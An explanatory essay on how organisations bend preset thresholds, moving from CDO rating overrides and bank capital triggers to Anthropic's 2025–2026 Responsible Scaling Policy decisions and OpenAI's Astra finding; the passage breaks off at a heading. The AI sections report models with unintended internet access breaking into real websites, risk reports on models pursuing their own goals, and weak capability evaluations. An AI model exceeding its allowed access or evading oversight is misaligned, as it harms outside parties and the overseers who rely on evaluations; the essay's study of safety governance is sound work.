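The person who wants to continue a project should not be able to change its limit alone. In a medical trial, an independent committee applies the stopping boundary, but a company that sets a limit for itself can usually withdraw it too, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause development. An organization may still need a way to change a limit if circumstances change or the original was wrong. It can require approval from someone with no stake in the project, or apply the new limit only to future projects. Either arrangement would stop a manager from raising a loss limit just because she is about to reach it.

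Announcing a limit can make it harder to change quietly, though this probably depends on who hears about it and what they want. Participants in the 1979 game told their limits to an experimenter who had no interest in their winning the prize. A manager who announces a limit to colleagues whose jobs depend on the project may face pressure to drop the limit. The medical journals that Goldacre and colleagues studied could see that researchers had not reported their declared outcomes, and mostly did not object. Publicity can also make a project harder to abandon if a chief executive has publicly promised that it will succeed without saying when it would stop.

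A new decision maker helps for a different reason, since that person has no earlier choice to defend. The best evidence is still the experiment with senior executives, where changing the decision maker was the most effective of the five methods. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested the idea in a working organization and found that separating the first decision from the later one reduced escalation only under some conditions. They found no support for another common recommendation, reducing the risk that comes with a project's failure. This seems to conflict with Simonson and Staw's finding that people escalate less when a bad outcome is less threatening, although the two remedies may differ.

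Thomas Schultze and Stefan Schulz-Hardt's 2022 replication of Staw's experiment also concerned a change of decision maker, and its results were mixed. Such results might be expected because a new manager may rely on forecasts that the old one wrote, or owe the job to the executive who approved the project. Replacing the manager also has a drawback, because the person who started a project often knows the most about it.

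Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, questioned whether a company needs to replace the decision maker if it treats the first investment as a real option. Two of them had worked on the 1997 experiments that supported bringing in a new decision maker. A manager who launches a product as a one-year test, with a decision due at the end, has not promised that it will succeed and may find it easier to close. If so, the company could keep the manager's knowledge of the project and still get a fairly unbiased decision, provided everyone understood from the start that the launch was a test.

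## Credit ratings and bank capital triggers under commercial pressure

Participants in the experiments by Heimer and colleagues bet 50 cents at a time, whereas in credit rating and bank supervision, hundreds of millions of dollars can depend on whether a number is above or below a preset threshold. The companies with the most at stake also help produce that number.

### How a model sized the safest slice

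A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a set of bonds backed by a pool of loans or other debts. The bank that arranges the deal divides the bonds into tranches, which bear losses in order. If the pool is worth $100 million and the top tranche is $70 million, the lower tranches absorb $30 million of losses before investors in the top tranche lose anything. The top tranche usually gets the highest rating, AAA, which lets the arranger pay less interest on it, so the arranger wants it to be as large as possible.

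Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined how an unnamed leading rating agency decided this for 916 CDOs. The detailed figures here come from an earlier draft, Griffin and Tang (2009), which reached the same main conclusions.

The agency started with a model. Its inputs were the quality of the debts in the pool, how long they ran, and how likely they were to default together, and it simulated thousands of possible futures. The agency also had a published standard for how rarely an AAA tranche may default. At the agency Fitch, for example, the limit was 0.08% over seven years. If losses on a pool exceed 30% in only 0.08% of the simulations, the model supports an AAA rating for the remaining 70%. In general,

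AAA share = 1 − *L*

where *L* is the loss rate that the pool exceeds with only the permitted probability.

For the second test, the arranger simulated the payments to each tranche and calculated the largest loss the tranche could survive, which had to be greater than *L*. The agencies gave arrangers their software for free, so an arranger usually knew the likely result before asking for a rating. It could redesign the deal until it passed, or pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency.

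### Which way the adjustments ran

The size of the AAA tranche was often not the one the model implied. The next table shows average shares of the whole deal.

| | Model | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 916 deals | 63.4% | +12.1 points | 75.5% |
| The fifth of deals with the lowest model share | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| The fifth of deals with the highest model share | about 85% | about 0 | 85.3% |

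About 84% of the adjustments made the AAA tranche larger. On average, they reduced the cushion beneath it by a third, from 36.6% of the deal to 24.5%. BBB tranches paid about 2.6 percentage points more interest than AAA ones, so moving 12% of the bonds in a $600 million deal from BBB to AAA would save the arranger nearly $1.9 million a year.

These adjustments were overrides, like the exceptions that hiring managers and bail judges made. The agencies defended them with an argument like Meehl's broken-leg example, that a model of the loan pool leaves out relevant facts, here the deal manager's experience, insurance against losses, and access to emergency cash. Griffin and Tang found that such features explained almost none of the adjustments. By far the best predictor of a large adjustment was a small AAA share in the model. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because if every deal ended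 up with about 75% AAA, those that started lowest would need the largest adjustment. The problem is that pools of very different quality ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

Griffin and Tang could not rule out that analysts had good reasons, missing from the data, for the adjustments. But in that case the adjusted tranches should have performed as well as other AAA tranches, and they were downgraded more severely. Only 37% of the AAA ratings in the sample were intact by July 2009. The odds of a worse downgrade were 21% to 38% higher for every ten points of extra adjustment, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. The largest adjustments went to the pools that the model rated as riskiest, and risky pools did badly in the crisis, so the adjustments may not have caused the downgrades. But that means the final ratings understated risks that the model had identified.

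The agency also departed from its own standard for the model. For more than nine in ten CDOs issued before April 2007, it used a default limit for AAA that met only its published standard for AA, the next main grade down. Around April 2007 it began applying the published standard to most new deals but kept assessing older deals by the laxer one. The laxer standard increased the AAA share of a deal by only 2.7 percentage points, but deals often passed by narrow margins. Taking both departures into account, Griffin and Tang estimated that the AAA tranches should have had an average rating of BBB.

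Moody's acknowledged a similar practice in a settlement of nearly $864 million. According to the Justice Department, the agency agreed that from 2004 it had used a more lenient standard for some AAA CDO tranches than the one it had published. Many arrangers and issuers knew about this, but Moody's did not publish it for the wider market.

### The agencies' defence of discretion

Deven Sharma, president of Standard & Poor's, defended the use of judgment in ratings before Congress (Sharma, 2008, *Testimony of Deven Sharma*). He said that committees made every rating decision, which brought in more experience and prevented any one analyst from setting a rating. He also said that analysts did not negotiate fees and that their pay did not depend on revenue from the companies they rated. Sharma admitted that the assumptions behind many mortgage ratings had failed, but said that virtually nobody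 had foreseen the fall in house prices.

This last point is a fair defence against the charge that the models were dishonest. It does not explain why adjustments to a model's results should mostly favour the arranger, or why the deals with larger adjustments did worse than others in the same crisis. A committee also protects against one careless or corrupt analyst better than against a motive that all its members share, because averaging their judgments leaves the common bias in place, as with the directors in the Mapco example.

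When the government prepared to sue the company, Standard & Poor's (2013) added that other agencies had independently given the disputed CDOs the same ratings. That agreement is less reassuring because the agencies were competing for the same customers. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If arrangers had only been shopping for the most favorable honest rating, tranches with a second AAA rating should have defaulted less often. The result fits better with agencies relaxing their judgments to match a competitor.

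A stricter rule would also have been vulnerable to this pressure. Sharma told Congress that regulators had found no evidence that agencies chose their models to win or keep market share. Standard & Poor's later admitted, in a $1.375 billion settlement, that business concerns had affected decisions about its rating models, according to the Justice Department. In July 2005, after negative feedback from the market, a senior manager reported that the company had "toned down and slowed down" the introduction of E3, an updated CDO model, according to the department's *Statement of Facts*. The manager cited an investment bank's comment that the company would lose business because of the new model.

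Exhibits collected by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee suggest how this worked in individual deals. In May 2006 an employee of Standard & Poor's forwarded a banker's argument for waiving the one test run that a deal had failed. Another exhibit quotes someone who was happy to comply with a requirement if the deal passed, but would ask for an exception if it failed. A test with that kind of exception can only help the arranger. These are fragments that investigators selected, so they cannot show how common such requests were.

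### Tying bank supervisors' hands

Congress tried to remove discretion from bank regulators who had been slow to act. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics accused US regulators of letting weak banks stay open while their losses grew. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that in about half the cases, supervision neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problems. Regulators could choose from many measures but preferred to work informally with the banks. GAO testified that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases, and proposed "tripwires" that would force them to act.

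A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. If it has $100 million in loans and owes depositors $95 million, its capital is $5 million, and it can lose that much and still repay its depositors in full. Any further losses fall on the government's deposit insurance fund. The 1991 law introduced prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories by their capital and requires harsher measures in each lower category. The next table gives the limits in 2011, from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011).

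| Category | Total capital, risk-weighted | Tier 1 capital, risk-weighted | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 4% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 3% | below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

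Tier 1 capital is mainly the owners' money, while total capital also includes items such as some long-term debt. The first two ratios divide capital by the bank's assets, with riskier assets given more weight. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by unweighted total assets.

A bank must meet all three limits to be in one of the top two categories, so a bank with ratios of 9%, 6% and 3.5% is undercapitalized even though the first two figures are adequate. Its good ratios cannot offset the bad one. An undercapitalized bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital, and regulators must generally close a critically undercapitalized bank within 90 days. An exception requires the bank's main regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, to agree and document their reasons. Regulators can also treat a bank more harshly than its ratios require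 if they find its practices unsafe.

### What the triggers did in the 2008 crisis

The law seemed to work at first. Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to four in 2004, but the economy was growing for most of that time, so most banks would have been healthier anyway. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often held more capital than the limits required, to avoid triggering them. If so, the law may have prevented some failures. But the officials were describing their own programme, and banks have other reasons to hold capital.

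The financial crisis tested the capital triggers more severely. Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest capital categories.

| What had happened by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved, mostly by merger, with little or no loss to the fund | 46 |
| Open and out of trouble | 30 |

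All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, although a main aim of the law was to prevent such losses. Another 25 banks failed without first triggering the law, including Washington Mutual, the country's largest savings and loan association. The median loss was 27.7% of assets for banks that had triggered the law and 29.1% for those that had not. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated the difference at one to three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

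This comparison is weaker evidence against the law than it seems, because it includes only banks that failed. It leaves out any that the law helped to save or that kept more capital because of it. With only 25 banks in one group, it could also miss a modest benefit. But it does not support the hope that regulators would close banks before they became a burden on the fund.

Regulators still valued the rule as a backstop. They told GAO that it empowered state officials to close critically undercapitalized banks despite heavy pressure to wait. The rule may have had less force for the largest banks. Some officials and an industry group said these banks were more likely to get financial help or extra time, and the government did rescue some of them, arguing that their failure would endanger the financial system.

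### Capital is a late signal

A bank's capital falls only after borrowers miss payments and the bank eventually records a loss. Nearly half of the banks that failed after triggering the law did so within two quarters of becoming undercapitalized. About 40% of them skipped the first warning category and went straight into one of the two lower ones. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by the banking regulators' inspectors general, also pointed to inherent limits in a system based on capital, although it concluded that regulators had applied the law appropriately.

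Better signals were available. The gap in the share of loans in arrears between banks that later failed and healthy banks had been widening since 2006. GAO built a statistical model that also used earnings, easily sold assets, unstable funding and the concentration of lending in a few sectors. In early 2008, it estimated an average 20% chance of failure within a year for the banks that would fail without triggering the law, compared with about 3% for healthy banks.

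Regulators had noticed many of the problems before the banks failed. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, more than four-fifths had been on a watch list, typically for 21 months before they failed. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure, and 28% received none until the last 90. Regulators acted sooner in later failures. The late trigger was only part of the problem, since officials were free to act earlier and often did not.

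GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would force them to act earlier. An early trigger usually produces more false alarms than a late one, and the industry can cite each false alarm as a reason to weaken the rule. GAO estimated that a bank whose share of bad loans was one standard deviation above average had a 7.8% chance of failing within a year, so about 12 banks at exactly that level would survive the year for every one that failed. The ratio would be lower for a trigger set there, because it would also catch banks with more bad loans, which fail more often. Some of the surviving banks would have needed attention anyway.

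### A number the bank helps to produce

The ratios in the law are precise, but someone has to estimate what a bank's loans are worth. Suppose the bank with $100 million in loans and $5 million in capital has a borrower who stops repaying a $4 million loan. The bank must estimate how much it will recover. The next table shows the result of each estimate, using only the leverage ratio and the 2% limit.

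| Share of the loan the bank expects to recover | Capital as a share of assets | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | Well capitalized |
| 75% | 4.0% | Adequately capitalized |
| 50% | 3.1% | Undercapitalized |
| 25% | 2.1% | Significantly undercapitalized |
| 0% | 1.0% | Critically undercapitalized |

A single uncertain estimate can move the bank through all five categories, and the managers who make that estimate may lose their jobs if they choose a low figure. Auditors and examiners can challenge the estimate, but often cannot prove it wrong until the borrower pays or goes bankrupt. This is elastic justification in Hsee's sense, even though the cutoff is a number. This discretion also makes capital an even later signal of trouble, because a struggling bank has the most reason to postpone recording a loss.

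In 2018 Matthew Plosser and João Santos found evidence that banks do skew such estimates. They studied large loans that several banks had made jointly, where each bank had separately estimated how likely the borrower was to default. Under international rules, a lower estimate can reduce the amount of capital a bank needs. Banks with lower capital ratios tended to give lower estimates than the other banks lending to the same borrower, so the borrower's actual risk cannot explain the difference. The estimates also shifted as the same bank's capital changed, which fits a wish to improve the ratio more closely than it fits a fixed difference in outlook between banks.

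When a burdensome action depends on a number, the affected party has reason to influence that number, and a firmer cutoff increases the reward for doing so. The party can skew an estimate, redesign the product until it just passes, ask for an exception or press for a more lenient model. An AI developer that runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities has similar opportunities. Having someone else measure helps only if the measurer does not need the affected party's business, and the rating agencies needed business from the issuers they rated.

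Bank supervisors are free to be stricter than the capital ratios require, but they need written reasons and a second agency's agreement to keep a critically undercapitalized bank open. The rating agency's analysts, by contrast, could depart from their model in either direction, and most of their departures favoured the customer. An organization that is mainly worried about leniency could copy the rules for bank supervisors, although these would not correct figures that were too favourable from the start.

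Even a rule that people override leaves evidence that a purely holistic judgment does not. Griffin and Tang could measure the adjustments and compare them with later downgrades only because the agency had recorded what its model implied for each deal. If the agency had published the model's figure with the final one, investors could have seen the adjustments before they bought the bonds.

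## Anthropic's threshold decisions, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, runs most of the tests for dangerous capabilities on its own models, and its executives decide what the results mean. Like a bank that estimates its own bad loans, it helps produce the evidence that can trigger burdensome obligations for it.

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework from any company. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft, and Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. A model that reached a capability threshold needed the next level of safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's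 RSP v3.0*.

### Departures from the first policy

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year of compliance with the policy. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four departures. It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced the tasks the policy named for testing autonomy. Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or try several times. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the safety buffer the policy called for, which was meant to give warning well before a larger model became dangerous.

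Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance, and the next version of the policy relaxed several of the rules it had failed to follow. The new deadline was six months, and Anthropic no longer had to name its tests in advance or show a buffer of a fixed size. It argued that preset tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

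A three-day delay to improve the tests is easy to defend, and Anthropic disclosed its departures, unlike most of the medical researchers Goldacre and colleagues checked. The missing test techniques are more worrying because their absence can only make a model look less capable than it is. Choosing tests after a model exists also gives a company the kind of freedom that produced many false results in the simulations by Simmons and colleagues.

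### Claude Opus 4 and the biology threshold

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had defined the threshold in words, as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The policy also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The policy left open which tests to use and how to interpret the results.

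Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one test, a small controlled trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

*Claude 4*, a technical primer on the models, reports that the internet group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, or 2.53 times as much. This was below Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk, 2.8 times, so a mechanical rule would have passed the model. But the groups were tiny, and each average came with a figure of plus or minus 13 points. If the 13 points are the spread among individual participants, and each group had nine people, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6. If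 they are the margin of error of the average itself, the range is wider.

Anthropic decided that a ratio of 2.53 was too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said the company did not claim to know that the model was risky, according to Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with a ratio of 1.70, stayed at ASL-2.

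The rating agency that Griffin and Tang studied mostly departed from its model in its customers' favour. Anthropic instead treated a passing score as a reason for more caution, and the preset default made it hard to do otherwise. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could still release Opus 4, with filters that screened conversations for weapons-related content and tighter security against theft. The case shows that a default can work when the safeguards still allow a release, but it does not test what the company would do if stopping were the only safeguard.

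Anthropic had also changed some of its promises before this decision. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, pointed out that Opus 4 reached ASL-3 while ASL-4 still had no public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. On May 14, about a week before the launch, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was many people getting round a model's filters, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic redefined the safeguard just before it had to meet it.

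### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

Anthropic considered two higher thresholds when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A model crossed the first, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It crossed the second, CBRN-4, if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons.

Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out that a model had reached the research threshold. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores, according to its system card, the document that describes Anthropic's tests of a new model. Because the scores no longer settled the question, the company relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher with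 the tools available then or soon after.

The survey was weaker evidence than this suggests. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and first proposed policies of this kind, had access to the questions. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely" within three months, defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that Anthropic would use their answers to decide on ASL-4, and the heading above the main question referred to abilities the company did not expect to see.

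Five employees had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges but had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR treated this as a significant problem in its first review. METR later removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct its report, and METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first version.

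Checking only the higher answers can bias a result even if every conversation is fair, because it can reduce the number of higher answers but never increase it. Suppose one of the five had misread the question and should have said "unlikely", and two of the other eleven had made the opposite mistake. Checking everyone would raise the number of higher answers from five to six, while checking only the five would lower it to four.

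METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, so METR is not a fully independent check, but Anthropic asked for no redactions.

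For the CBRN-4 threshold, Anthropic ran a trial in which experts got slightly less help from Opus 4.6 than from its predecessor and made slightly more critical errors. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold but said it was substantially uncertain, partly because it knew little about who might attempt CBRN weapons and what help they would need. Under time pressure, the company had also used Opus 4.6 itself to fix problems in the tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says the company allowed too little time and reports that the researcher Peter Wildeford called its reasons for ruling out ASL-4 flimsy.

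Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed the research threshold required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. These reports explain how the company limits the danger from a model that pursues its own goals. The research threshold required such a report and ASL-3 security, which was already in place. Finding that a model had crossed the threshold would have changed little, so Anthropic had less reason to prefer the opposite finding.

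The CBRN-4 weapons threshold had no such arrangement. Finding that a model had crossed it would have required ASL-4 safeguards, which did not yet exist. Anthropic had added new safeguards for Opus 4 on the basis of doubt alone, but for Opus 4.6 it admitted substantial doubt about CBRN-4 and kept its existing safeguards.

### Version 3.0 and the zone of ambiguity

On February 24, 2026, two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, for example, Claude now passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

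Slower, more realistic tests have not resolved the uncertainty. Anthropic said that the results of an extensive laboratory trial it had supported were still ambiguous, and that more powerful models appear before such studies end. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), published the same month, reports a trial of this kind. Among 153 novices working in a real laboratory, help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

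That result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but by the time it appeared Anthropic had released both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The trial may also have been too small to detect a real effect. If it had two groups of about equal size, and about half of the people without AI completed a task, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 16 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a gain of ten points. A larger trial would be more precise but might take even longer.

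Anthropic also justified the new policy by saying that governments had become less interested in regulating AI and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace of AI development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Version 3.0 therefore separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards as Anthropic's own commitment but moved security against theft by governments to its industry recommendations. It also replaced the general commitment to pause with a promise to delay development only in limited circumstances, such as when Anthropic had clear evidence that it was well ahead of its competitors.

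Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a promise to publish two documents. One is a roadmap of safety goals that it grades itself against but does not treat as binding. The other is a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers its models together, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it believes the benefits justify the risks. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. Version 3.0 mostly loosened the last of the five things an organization can fix in advance, the action that follows a verdict.

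Version 3.0 also removed AI R&D-4, the research threshold that Opus 4.6 had been approaching, which was defined as the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. The remaining research threshold was close to the old AI R&D-5, which required a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, said he had begun pushing for a new policy in February 2025, long before Opus 4.6 existed. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic rewrote the policy just to accommodate that model, although it did remove the threshold soon after finding it hard to rule out that the model had reached it.

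### Later changes to the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes that followed. Version 3.2 changed only oversight, letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request an outside review. The other three versions each reworded a threshold.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress means twice the progress in AI capabilities overall, not researchers who are twice as productive | Readers had pointed out that the wording was ambiguous |
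| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which now asks whether a model can replace scarce human experts | To follow the threat of concern more closely |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it is dramatically faster than it would be without AI | A steady trend may simply continue instead of accelerating |

The policy gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, rather than 18 times.

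The July change matters if, for example, a chip shortage would have slowed progress to a 3-fold gain a year without AI tools, but AI keeps it at 9-fold. A 9-fold gain equals two successive 3-fold gains, so AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been. Under version 3.4 this does not cross the threshold, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect AI research that keeps speeding itself up, and admits that this has been hard to define. It also counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost.

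Each change in the table has a sensible reason, but each also settled a question in favour of a narrower threshold. Mowshowitz worried that the new weapons wording leaves out other ways a model might help. A company that rewords its criteria while watching its models improve can end up with criteria that its models do not meet, even if nobody intends this. Publishing every change with its reason at least lets outsiders look for this pattern.

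### Pressure to say no

Karnofsky, an Anthropic insider, said that the old policy's requirements were distorting the company's risk assessment, although he did not think it had made any unreasonable calls. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, they would have required it to pause or slow down alone, which he thought could badly damage the company with little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the capabilities and that the safeguards were on track.

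His account of the pressure is believable, partly because it is awkward for his employer, though it also supported the change he was arguing for. His view that Anthropic's calls were still reasonable is weaker evidence, because the people in Kunda's review who reasoned toward a preferred answer also felt objective. METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 gives him some independent support, but METR did not review the weapons decision, where a "yes" would have placed a heavier burden on the company.

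Karnofsky still thought fixed commitments could be useful. He believed the old policy had made Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for weapons, because it made many teams with other priorities work toward one public goal. He thought that goal worked because it was ambitious but achievable, whereas nobody could see how to meet the demands of the higher levels in time. He also expected Risk Reports to be more honest if an unwelcome conclusion did not automatically force the company to stop. This is plausible given how banks estimate their losses when capital is short, but a threshold with milder consequences also gives less protection when a model really has crossed it. Under version 3.4, for example, if a model crosses the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic must extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on the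 threat, but it no longer has to reach ASL-4.

Critics saw the new policy as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions. He wrote that the new policy's central principle is trust, because Anthropic can change the policy at any time. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause, but said it had always kept the right to revise the policy.

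The text of the earlier policy supports both sides. Williams and Freund, in their assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors failed to match them. The promise to pause had therefore always been conditional, but Anthropic had let people believe it was firmer.

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0, then came to view it more favourably. They think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an open admission to a promise a company would not keep. They think the Risk Reports and the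 roadmap make up for some of the loss, depending on how Anthropic uses them.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering the period up to July 15. The latest wording of the research threshold had taken effect only a week before that cutoff. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) says the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview.

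Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). If that is right, the July rewording probably did not decide the verdict. But the company had to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

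It also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from very low to low, and disclosed a failure in the safeguards it had introduced with Opus 4. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological weapons filters had not run on 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). As with the surgical checklists, deciding on an action in advance had not ensured that people carried it out. The new policy does require Anthropic to report such lapses, and Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, was won over by the amount of unwelcome information in this one.

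He was less convinced by some of its arguments. Anthropic reasoned partly that it would notice if its models behaved dangerously. But it had unintentionally given models access to the internet in 141,006 test runs, and they broke into real websites three times during those runs. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for outside experts to review the report but did not.

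Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had so far made good decisions about which models to release, but he no longer took its thresholds literally. He expected the company to reword a threshold if a model that seemed harmless crossed it, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold covered it. He would rather the company honoured its thresholds even when doing so seemed pointless, because people in a hurry to launch will usually find a reason to discount a result.

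## OpenAI's decision that Astra met its Critical threshold

In August 2026, while Anthropic was explaining why its models did not need a pause, its competitor OpenAI slowed work on an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of the two danger levels in its safety framework, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra had. Both companies were preparing to list on the stock market, and a slowdown could put them on different release schedules, as Axios pointed out in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to prefer finding that Astra was below Critical.

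### What the framework had fixed

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. Version 2 (2025), which OpenAI was using when it tested Astra, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

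For cyberattacks, the two levels differ as follows.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
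| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, and add safeguards before releasing it or using it widely inside the company | Have sufficient safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified what Critical safeguards must achieve |

The framework also calls for extra safeguards during development even if OpenAI has only forecast that a model will reach Critical, so the company did not need to be certain before it acted.

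The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision. The chief executive or designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so they are less independent than the committee that monitors a medical trial.

### What it left open

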